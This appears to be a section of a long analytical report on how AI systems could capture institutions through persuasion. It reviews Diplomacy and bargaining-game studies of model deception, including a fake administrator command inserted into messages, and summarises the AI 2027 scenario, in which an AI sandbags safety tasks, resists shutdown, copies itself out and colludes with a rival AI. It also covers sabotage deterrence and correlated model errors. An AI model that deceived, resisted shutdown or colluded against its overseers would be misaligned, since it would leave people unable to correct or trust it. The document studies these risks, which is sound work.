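Costello and colleagues also found that instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Such safeguards work against people who misuse a model, but they would do less against a misaligned AI that ignored its instructions when nobody could check.

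### Alliances in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy tests bargaining among several rivals. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling a majority of 18 (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*). All units are equally strong, so taking a defended position usually requires support from a second unit, often an ally's. Players negotiate in private before each move, then reveal their orders at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. A leading player must therefore stop the others from uniting, and a weak player survives by finding a neighbour who would rather fight someone else.

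Li and colleagues found in records of human games that eventual winners used tactics such as reasoning, reassurance and rapport-building more often than losers did. These tactics correlated only weakly with gains in any one year (at most 0.24), and a player who is doing well may simply have more to discuss.

Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in the board game Diplomacy in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate program for planning moves. Later analysis attributed its wins mainly to good strategy and less to its negotiation with other players. General-purpose models did poorly at first. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reported that o1, an OpenAI model, did worse when players could negotiate than when they could not.

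By August 2025, general-purpose models could play complete games of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had a range of models each play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models usually scored higher. Prompts urging aggressive play also raised one small model's wins from three games in ten to nine in ten.

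OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, and it stayed on good terms with the other players while building a large army. Players usually turn against whoever is growing strongest, and pluralists count on institutions to do the same. Institutions would offer much less protection against an AI that could gain power without provoking that reaction. The opponents in these games were weak models, though, so this is only an early sign that an AI might be able to do so.

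The researchers tracked the promises of four models, which broke 35% to 51% of them. The models mostly kept promises to stay neutral but broke 60% to 78% of promises to attack together or support another player. They probably broke some promises by mistake, since the count included failures to act and the game rejected 6% to 14% of their orders as invalid.

In the experiment closest to divide and rule, six powers were all hostile to a seventh, which had one round of talks to improve its position. The researchers varied its method of persuasion between trials. Lies moved a rival away from open hostility 11% of the time. Both lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Inserting a fake command from an administrator into a message worked 31% of the time.

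These figures measure a change in a rival's recorded attitude, so they do not show that the hostile bloc broke up. All six rivals also ran on a small model, Mistral-Small, and had no instructions to resist. Stronger models may be harder to fool. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports one test in which deception by GPT-5.4 had an effect of 0.37 on the small model Gemma 4-31B but only 0.03 on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

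### One human against three AIs

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a simpler game with less planning and more bargaining. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border, so they depend on others for information. They bargain in private, and nothing enforces their agreements.

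In one recorded game, the AI playing Yellow divided its rivals. It hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, then allied with both Blue and Green. On turn 6 it persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used Blue's support to recover, and on turn 17 turned on Blue and won.

Forty human volunteers played a total of 82 games, each against three AIs, and won 41.5% of them. AI agents drawn from the same mix of strong and weak models won 22.0% from the same starting positions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, won 44.6%. Humans made more counteroffers than the AIs but far fewer promises of support, about one for every 16 deals compared with six for the typical AI. They kept 65% of their agreements and the mixed AI agents kept 70%, a difference that could be due to chance.

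The AI agents' private reasoning showed that they sent deceptive messages in about 20% of negotiations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31%. Yet Gemini kept 78% of its agreements, more than the humans did. A partner that keeps most of its promises and lies when it matters is much harder to catch than one that often breaks them.

The researchers then changed the agents' instructions or options and compared how often they won across 162 starting positions.

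| Change | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Negotiation with one partner only | 16.7% |
| Harder bargaining | 30.9% |
| Asking for more support from opponents | 30.9% |
| Deception when useful | 32.7% |

Access to several parties was therefore useful in itself, and so was lying, but lying does not help in every game. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid discovery by the rest of the crew. The AI impostors mostly gave vague answers instead of telling outright lies, and their deception rarely helped them win. This may be because Among Us players argue in a shared meeting, where everyone hears the same story, while O'Neill's players bargained in separate private channels. The games and models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only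 weak evidence that private channels make deception more effective.

In a shared discussion, whoever speaks first can direct the group against a chosen victim. In the voting games of *SocialGym* (2026), after one AI player called for a vote against someone, 65% of the other players' votes went to that target, compared with 24% by chance. Public commitments also offer limited protection. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that six models broke promises they had announced to the group between 54% and 68% of the time on average. The models were making single decisions, so they could not lose future partners by breaking a promise.

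### From players to institutions

In O'Neill's game, the only penalty for treachery is the other players' reaction. An institution can also look up what a partner wrote last year, ask a lawyer to read the agreement, and sue if the partner breaks it. Important decisions often need several signatures, so an AI that persuades one official may still face a sceptical colleague. Officials also have weeks to call their counterparts at other institutions. These safeguards should make Yellow's double alliance harder to maintain than it was in the game.

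On the other hand, players of these games know who their rivals are and that any of them may lie. An official usually regards an AI adviser as a tool with no stake in the outcome, and may never think to check what it told another agency. Records of what it said help only if someone compares them. A large institution also gives an AI more people to try to persuade. If one official refuses, the AI can approach another.

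Because the researchers told the AIs to persuade or to win, the experiments measure ability and provide little evidence about whether a misaligned AI would choose to divide its users. The experiments also used older models than the strongest ones now available, so the results may understate what current systems can do.

### An experiment with competing teams

Researchers could close part of this gap with a simulated city. In each group, three teams of three people would run a regulator, a bank and a newspaper for two weeks. The teams would compete for cash prizes, giving them some reason to keep information to themselves. Each team would have its own AI adviser and some records it could check without the adviser's help.

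The advisers would be honest in half of the groups. In the other half, the researchers would secretly instruct them to keep the teams apart so that a fictional contractor could win control of the city's payment system. Two of the three teams could block the contractor by voting together before the last day. The contractor would be harmless in the honest groups, so blocking it there would be a mistake.

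The groups would also follow one of three rules about sharing:

- Teams may not tell each other what their advisers said.
- Teams may share it if they wish.
- Whenever an adviser makes a claim about another team, that team automatically receives a copy.

The main result would be how often the contractor gained control under each rule. Researchers should also record when someone first became suspicious and how often teams wrongly blocked the harmless contractor. Without the harmless contractor as a comparison, a rule that only made teams distrust every contractor would look like a success.

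People in the same group influence one another, so each group would count as a single observation. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the contractor's success rate from 60% to 30%, the researchers would need about 40 groups in each of the six conditions. That makes 240 groups and 2,160 people, fewer than Velez and colleagues recruited.

If teams that were free to share information did no better than teams that were forbidden to, their main problem would probably be a lack of motive to share, and requiring disclosure would make sense. If the contractor still won when sharing was automatic, sharing would not be enough, and the next trial could give the teams better independent records. Two weeks would be too short to test whether an AI could keep its stories consistent for years. A smaller group of working officials and lawyers could play for six months, with staff changing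 partway through, to test whether newcomers who read the old files notice what their predecessors missed.

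## The United States and China: a scenario and a proposal

An agency that suspects its AI adviser can call another agency, and a company can take a rival to court. Governments have no authority above them, so each must judge for itself whether another country's AI is a threat. Two works from spring 2025 reach opposite conclusions about the effect of fearing a rival country. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, fear of China leads Americans to keep using a system they have reason to distrust. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect fear to restrain countries, because each would sabotage any rival that came close to dominance.

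### The "race" ending

The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. In the scenario, the leading American AI company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is the fictional DeepCent.

By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned. Its goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. OpenBrain's weaker AIs discover that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been sabotaging those tasks. Researchers write a memo, which a whistleblower gives to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause.

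So plenty of people notice. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep Agent-4 running, and they know that DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario has two endings from this point. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running, and people also have to consent to each later step.

| Date in the story | What happens | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
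| October 2027 | Agent-4 stays in use | The committee votes 6–4 to continue |
| October 2027 | Light retraining makes the warning signs disappear | OpenBrain's leaders accept this as a repair |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests | OpenBrain deploys it and gives it more autonomy |
| November 2027 | China offers major concessions in return for a joint pause | The US president refuses |
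| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises cabinet officials, members of Congress and generals | They come to depend on it |
| 2028 | Each country's AI warns that the other country is building terrifying weapons | Commanders take humans out of the loop |
| 2029 | The two AIs propose a joint successor, Consensus-1, to keep the peace | Both governments accept it |
| Early 2030 | Robot factories spread into areas where people live | Governments give permission |

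The story turns to open violence in mid-2030, when Consensus-1 releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone because people are in the way of its expansion. AI 2027 puts the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control at December 2027. By 2029 the AIs have already taken over through advice, favours and deception, although Agent-5 might also blackmail a stubborn official, and from 2028 the AIs' growing arsenals would make resistance hopeless.

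According to AI 2027, the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so the scenario doesn't depend on an AI that could talk anyone into anything. That is a modest assumption after Hackenburg's experiments, in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters. Agent-5 also has an advantage that no lobbyist has, because it advises most of the people an opposing lobbyist would try to reach.

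### Eight decisions with a common cause

A scenario that needs eight decisions to go the AI's way sounds unlikely. If each independently had an 80% chance of doing so, the chance of all eight would be about 17%.

These decisions are not independent. Fear of China drives the committee's vote, the president's refusal and the arms build-up, and from December 2027 the people deciding get their advice from Agent-5. Suppose this fear is strong in half of possible worlds, where each decision has a 95% chance of favoring the AI, and weaker in the other half, where the chance is 65%. The average for a single decision is still 80%, but the chance that all eight favor the AI is now about 35%, roughly twice what it would be if they were independent. The figures are invented to show how a shared fear can make a long chain of mistakes more likely.

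The refusal of China's offer is among the least convincing steps in the scenario. China's leader is frightened, most of the American public supports talks, and the United States would negotiate from a position of strength. OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president by asking, "Why stop when we are winning?" A real president might say the same, but could easily take the deal instead. The 6–4 vote could also have gone the other way. OpenAI did stop using its research model after the Hugging Face attack, though that did not mean giving up a lead over China.

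### What the authors have changed

The title misled many readers about the date. In a note added in November 2025, the authors said that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecast had since moved back further, to the early 2030s for autonomous AI coding and around 2034 for superintelligence.

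The forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts slightly earlier.

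The original story had one dominant American company, while AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) has three, with OpenBrain only a month ahead, which is closer to the industry as it was in 2026. The new story also corrects what Kokotajlo calls a flaw in the original's more hopeful "slowdown" ending, in which Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down.

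In the new version, Agent-4 fights back by dividing its opponents. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with DeepCent's AI. After the United States shuts it down, it spreads copies of itself across the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the Americans got rid of it because it refused to be a tool of their dominance. It admits they have reason not to trust it fully but argues they should trust the United States even less.

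More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, start using Agent-4 for minor tasks. A country without a leading AI of its own would otherwise depend on an American one, and Agent-4 gives it an alternative. The United States responds by threatening sanctions and offering to share 15% of its AI computing power among countries that let American inspectors into their data centres. Its closest allies accept the offer, but the others take it as confirmation that they would still depend on Washington.

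### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that only one side in *AI 2027* gets much stronger. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reprints his essay and answers it. Buterin points out that the story has cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet a year later people have no better defence against a germ than they do today. He estimates that cleaner air, rapid testing and stronger immune defences could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. Even partial protection might deter an AI that already held a powerful position and could lose it.

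His point about persuasion matters more for a takeover without force. He argues that nobody should have to face a superintelligent persuader alone, because each person could have a slightly less capable AI of their own, running locally and loyal to them. If time is short, it may be enough to give these AIs to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the main decisions. He thinks the danger comes from one actor getting far ahead, so he opposes racing to beat China and wants the technology to spread.

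Kokotajlo asks who would build the loyal AI, since in the race ending nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He imagines OpenBrain absorbing or crushing its American competitors. DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese adviser anyway. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had a trustworthy AI, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. He agrees with Buterin that later dates leave more time for defences, and that real events would probably be messier than his story.

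Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought a company six months behind could still mount a defence, because robots and factories take years to build. The disagreement is partly about what kind of contest this would be. At Agent-4's pace, OpenBrain makes a year of ordinary progress in algorithms every week, so a rival two months behind lacks more than eight years of such progress. That gap could be decisive if the contest depended only on intelligence, but it matters less when the task is to install air filters in every building. Capturing institutions falls somewhere between the two, because it needs no factories but officials still have to meet, sign documents and persuade colleagues.

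Davidson also proposed a test. OpenBrain's staff could separately ask the AI and a group of human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the AI missed a good idea that the experts had found, it might be holding back. Kokotajlo answered that outside experts could already list reforms that OpenAI has not adopted, and that few people treat this as proof of bad intent. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who also took part, replied that OpenAI would respond if the government and nearly all of civil society demanded the reforms. Kokotajlo accepted that it would matter if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but he had imagined that the leaders would trust it and a few junior staff would be worried. For years, South Africa's governing party likewise had members who knew about the corruption, but too few of them were ready to act.

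Cotra proposes a way to narrow the gap between the leader and everyone else. She fears that a fast-improving AI company could leave the world dependent on its AI for protection from that same AI. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would have to verify both. Selling the model would give Buterin's defenders better tools, but it would not help if the model were misaligned. Cotra also warns that keeping several companies level leaves each less time for safety work.

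### Sabotage as a check

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tries to build the first superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals therefore have reason to disrupt its training runs by hacking or, in the extreme case, to bomb its data centres. A government that expects this will not try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the major AI powers are already in this position.

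This avoids the incentive problem that defeated Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's rivals could profit from Anthropic's exclusion, but China cannot profit from American dominance. China also doesn't need to decide whether the American AI is aligned, because China loses either way.

The threat works only if rivals know that a country is making such a bid, where it keeps the hardware, and how close it is to success. The country itself must know what would provoke an attack, and must be able to tell a limited attack on its AI project from the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want countries to communicate the steps of escalation clearly, be more open about their data centres, and build them far from cities.

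Suppose that a successful bid for dominance is worth 10 to a country and that sabotage would cost it 5. The threat of sabotage will deter the country only if the chance of sabotage is above two-thirds. The rival must detect the bid, be willing to attack and succeed. If each of these has an 80% chance, independently of the others, the overall chance of sabotage is about 51% and the bid is still worth making. At 90% each, the overall chance is about 73% and the bid is no longer worth making. The numbers are made up, but deterrence that depends on three conditions fails easily if any one of them is weak.

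Critics doubt the visibility condition most. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show whether the computers inside are serving customers or designing a better AI. In *AI 2027*, China learns about OpenBrain's progress from spies, and the Americans catch the last one in August 2027, a month before Agent-4 appears. Speed makes this worse, because if a year of research takes a week, a government that spends a month confirming a report falls about four years of research behind.

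Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that victims may struggle to trace AI-assisted attacks. That may tempt a saboteur, but a country that cannot tell who crippled its data centre may retaliate against the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of their AI rather than fall behind a rival. Officials willing to take that risk may accept the risk of sabotage too.

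They reject a voluntary halt to AI development because nobody could verify it. Sabotage has a similar but smaller weakness, since a government can act on strong suspicion, whereas a treaty would require proof. However, acting on suspicion also means attacking harmless projects.

The two works make different predictions about what a frightened rival would do. In *AI 2027*, China's leader knows that OpenBrain's system may be out of control and that China is falling behind. The theory of mutual sabotage implies that he should attack, but he asks for a treaty. His restraint is believable because an attack on a country with nuclear weapons could start a war at once, while the danger from its AI is uncertain and may be months away.

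In AI Futures Project's follow-up story, the threat of sabotage helps Agent-4. Agent-4 spreads fear of American plans, and Iranian drones strike a data centre in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Elaris Labs, which has the only leading AI on humanity's side. By then Agent-4 has copies around the world, so it has less to fear from an attack on any one site than a company that depends on huge data centres. A threat of sabotage protects people only if it is directed at the dangerous project. An AI could misdirect the threat by persuading an air force that the real danger lay elsewhere, as Wirecard did with BaFin.

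### Would sabotage catch a takeover through commerce?

Mutual sabotage is a response to "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a loss of control without such a bid, similar to the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Companies and armed forces adopt AI to keep up with their rivals, until it is too expensive to switch off and people have lost the skills to take back control.

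A foreign intelligence service watching this would see rising exports and efficient ministries. It might report that the rival was becoming more competitive, which would give its own government a reason to buy more AI. Competitiveness is the third part of the strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, after deterrence and keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. They want legal limits on what AI agents may do and careful integration of AI into military command, but a government that followed their advice on competition would still be adding to the dependence they warn about.

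Sabotage would also lack a suitable target. By the time dependence on the AI was obvious, it would be running hospitals, payments and power grids from ordinary commercial data centres, and attacking those centres would look like attacking civilians. If companies in both countries used the same AI, disabling it abroad would not make a government feel safe at home. A government might even be slow to warn a rival whose ministries were following bad advice, because the resulting bad governance would weaken that rival.

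*AI 2027* illustrates the problem of detecting a takeover. In 2028 the American economy is booming, and politicians advised by Agent-5 are generous to people who have lost their jobs. The remaining critics sound like conspiracy theorists. Only DeepCent's AI understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it could. A Chinese AI has therefore detected the takeover, but it has its own reasons not to tell anyone.

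### Bargains between AIs

DeepCent's AI makes a deal with Agent-5 instead. Cotra thinks such a deal could happen in reality. She writes that if the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. They would only need to agree that each could get more of what it wanted without humans in charge.

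Trust is difficult because either AI might cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that two AIs could jointly build a third that both trust, and AI Futures Project adds a way to enforce the deal. The new AI would gradually replace the two originals while each watched the other. If one side cheated when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight both its rival and the 30% of its own computers that already ran the new AI. Humans could use the same method if they knew how to build an AI that reliably kept to a treaty. In the race ending, only the AIs know how, and they design Consensus-1 to serve themselves while the governments believe it will serve both nations.

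In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Finnveden gave several reasons to expect AIs to do better at such deals than people. Widely used AIs would probably find a way to communicate. People are unlikely to credibly offer a large share of all future resources. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thought people might eventually be unable to judge the technical proposals. Another commenter added that any tools a superintelligence gave people to verify a deal might be rigged.

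The number of conspirators also matters. Any member of Montesinos's large network could have exposed him, but if the United States and China each relied on one AI system, a conspiracy between those systems would have only two parties, however many copies of each were running. The OpenAI agents that gathered on a message board in 2026 showed how quickly AIs can start working together, but they came from one company, so they are weak evidence of how rivals with different goals would behave.

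Davidson thought that humans had advantages too, because AIs can talk to them about as easily as to one another, and because humans have courts and contracts that they want to preserve. AIs that plan to seize power together, by contrast, are promising to keep their word to each other while breaking it to everyone else. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after they win. Finnveden replied that the AIs would try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power afterwards, so that they did not have to rely on promises. He also doubted that a few well-meaning people could give an AI rights that a later government could not take away.

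Both endings of *AI 2027* involve a bargain with an AI, and people do much better in the slowdown ending. In AI Futures Project's summary of that ending, China's AI is misaligned but weaker than America's, which obeys its human overseers. The United States gives the Chinese AI some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. People can negotiate successfully because a stronger AI on their side can check the terms.

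The follow-up story has a worse bargain. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner threaten war and together obtain three-quarters of space, leaving a quarter to the American AI and the humans it represents. The White House knows the terms, but China's government does not. Its own AI has betrayed it, and the Americans later overthrow that government. A deal between AIs can thus also be a deal between some humans against others, which makes it easier to get one group to agree.

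### When one AI informs on another

A conspiracy of AIs would be fragile if any member could gain by exposing it. One commenter suggested that an AI might rather help humanity defeat two other AIs in return for 80% of future resources than split everything three ways with them.

Whether it would prefer this depends on how much it trusts each side and how much it wants. Suppose an AI thinks the three-way pact has a 60% chance of succeeding and being honoured. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, the pact is worth 60% of a third, or 20% of everything. It should take people's offer of 80% of everything if it thinks the chance that they will honour it is above one in four. If people offer only 5%, it should refuse even if it trusts them completely.

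But if 1% of future resources gave an AI nearly everything it cared about, a larger share would add little, and it would inform whenever it thought people were more than 60% likely to give it that 1%. Davidson made this point about AIs that gain less and less from extra resources, and Finnveden agreed that his own pessimism applied to resource-hungry ones. Nobody knows which kind developers will produce. A small reward could be worth offering anyway, because people would lose little by offering it if the AI turned out to want more.

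An informer is also more likely when there are more separate conspirators. If each would inform with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 36% with two conspirators and 67% with five. A contest between two national AIs is therefore less likely to produce an informer than one among several. The AIs' choices might not be independent, however, because AIs built alike might all make the same choice.

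People would also have to know which AI to believe, since an accused AI can accuse its accuser. AI Futures Project's follow-up works through such a case, although the informer there is an aligned AI rather than a conspirator who changes sides. The US government orders Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is telling the truth, but Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it points out everything suspicious in Elara-3's. Human experts can conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned.

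That is enough for the president to shut it down. Chinese experts study the same published results with the help of DeepCent's AI, now Agent-4's partner, and lean towards the opposite conclusion, that the Americans rejected Agent-4 because it would not serve their ambitions. They misread the evidence because the AI helping them interpret it has an interest in the outcome.

Davidson expected some evidence to be simple enough for people to understand, such as signs that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its data centre. Finnveden saw two obstacles. An AI may know things that people cannot check, and it can hide a false step in an argument so long that nobody can find the error. Both problems grow with the AI's abilities, so informers are most useful early, while people can still confirm what they say. Rewards should also depend on that confirmation, because otherwise an AI could earn one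 by falsely accusing a rival.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Both stories include a treaty. In the follow-up, the governments arrange it late, without devices ready to check how computers are used, so they have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months. According to a note to the story, even this works only because people had invested in verification beforehand. Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware and insists that it cover military projects, which he considers the main source of danger.

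The real governments of the United States and China began with smaller steps. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries recognised that the most capable AI could cause serious harm. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps gave either country the right to inspect the other's data centres.

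Neither story depends on the danger that the nuclear commitment guards against. In *AI 2027*, the AIs gain power through advice, factories and new weapons. In the follow-up, they fail to break into any country's nuclear command system but still force a settlement. A more relevant agreement would cover what AIs tell each government about the other. In the original story, both militaries rearm in 2028 because their own AIs warn them about the other side's weapons. If the two governments had a channel for comparing such warnings, and inspectors who could visit the supposed weapons sites, they might discover that both warnings served the same purpose.

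## Institutions that rely on the same few AI models

In *AI 2027*, two rival armies rearm because each army's AI warns it about the other. The problem can be simpler within a single country, where a court, a regulator and a newspaper that would never take orders from one another may all ask the same AI model for advice. If the model is wrong or serves a hidden interest, they may all miss the same thing at once.

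### What judges and agencies use

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal judges, and 112 responded. More than 60% of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). The true share could be lower, because judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

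Few of the federal judges surveyed used AI often. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 5.4% used it daily and 17% weekly, while 38.4% had never used any of the tools listed. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Reed Smith's *Live from Judicial Orbit* reports that only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents or make decisions.

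The most popular product was the AI research tool of the legal database Westlaw, which 38.4% had used, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT. Two judges who chose different products could still be consulting the same model, because a legal research tool may run on a model from one of the big AI companies. An institution that wants to know whether it relies on the same model as other institutions has to ask its suppliers which model they use, and ask again after each update.

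Even light use can affect the substance of a case. The legal article *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes how some judges ask models for the ordinary meaning of a disputed word. In one case, *Ross*, the majority and the dissent both turned to the same company's product, citing competing ChatGPT queries about whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge. Readers could see this conflict because the judges disclosed their queries, but they could not tell from a judgment that a clerk had privately taken a model's advice.

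Government departments also share suppliers, and many therefore had to remove Claude after President Trump's order against Anthropic. Newspapers may struggle to find out how much they depend on AI. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) argues that neither editors nor software are likely to remain able to distinguish human from machine writing, so an outlet that wants only human work will have to publish only authors it trusts. The judges' figures are a poor guide to AI use in newsrooms and legislatures, which work to shorter deadlines and may rely on AI more.

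### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose five institutions each have a 0.3 chance of noticing a capture. If these chances are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so at least one notices with probability of about 0.83.

If all five rely on one AI model, and a fault in the model hides the capture from all of them 40% of the time, the chance that anyone notices falls to 0.6 × 0.83, or 0.50. Doubling the number of institutions raises it only to 0.58. Adding more cannot raise it above 0.60, because in the other 40% of cases none of them can detect the capture.

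Other arrangements do better, as the same assumptions show.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one institution notices |
|---|---|
| Five, fully independent | 0.83 |
| Five sharing one model | 0.50 |
| Ten sharing one model | 0.58 |
| Five, split three and two between two models whose faults are independent | 0.58 |
| Five, each with a different model, all faults independent | 0.63 |
| Four sharing one model, one working without AI | 0.62 |
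| Three sharing one model, two working without AI | 0.70 |

One institution that works without the model adds more than any number of extra ones that use it. Even if it noticed a capture only 10% of the time, the overall chance of noticing one would be 0.51, slightly higher than when all five institutions share the model.

These numbers are illustrative, and it is optimistic to assume that the fault is a random error that hides some captures and not others. A misaligned adviser would hide the captures it was carrying out itself, so in the cases that matter most the 40% could approach 100%. Only institutions that worked without the adviser would then be an obstacle to takeover.

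### How alike the models' mistakes are

Using several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they often don't fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

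Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Each institution will usually want an accurate model, so institutions may end up with models that make similar mistakes even if they choose different companies.

The pattern also appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, perhaps partly because the vote included weak models. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

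A correct answer was therefore almost always available, but voting could not identify it. Pluralists who hope that one honest check is enough face the same problem, because a lone dissenter helps only if somebody investigates its finding instead of outvoting it. An agency that consults several models should treat disagreement as a reason to check the original evidence, even when 14 out of 15 models agree. This would take time because models often disagree.

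Forecasting tests give a more precise measure of how little a second model's opinion may add. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

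If *n* advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent advisers, and no number of such models is worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how far the models share mistaken beliefs. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and all three models forecast the same events. Two people who gave the same tosses of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure without sharing any bias. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

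Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the truth but not detectably towards the models' answers. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users also forecast much better than these models did, so they had less reason to defer to the models than a busy official might.

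Shared errors can also weaken an AI auditor. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. A regulator that uses AI to check a bank's AI-written report could miss errors that the two systems share.

In the same paper's simulated job market, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of this agreement was error. But if newspapers, regulators and prosecutors used similar models to sort tips, the models might all make the same mistake and rate a whistle-blower's true story as implausible.

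### Finnveden's two reasons

So far the failures have been accidents. Finnveden has given two reasons why the checks that restrain people might fail against power-seeking AIs. He had violent takeover in mind, but both reasons apply equally to capture by persuasion and money.

AIs are far more alike than people are. A large human conspiracy needs thousands of participants, and one of them is likely to cause trouble. An AI conspiracy of the same size might involve only a handful of models, each running in many copies. Developers can copy software exactly, whereas every human brain grows separately, from genes and a culture that vary from person to person. Training a leading model is also so expensive that it makes financial sense to train a few and use them everywhere. Companies may adapt a model to particular jobs, but a hidden goal in the base model could survive in every version built on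 it.

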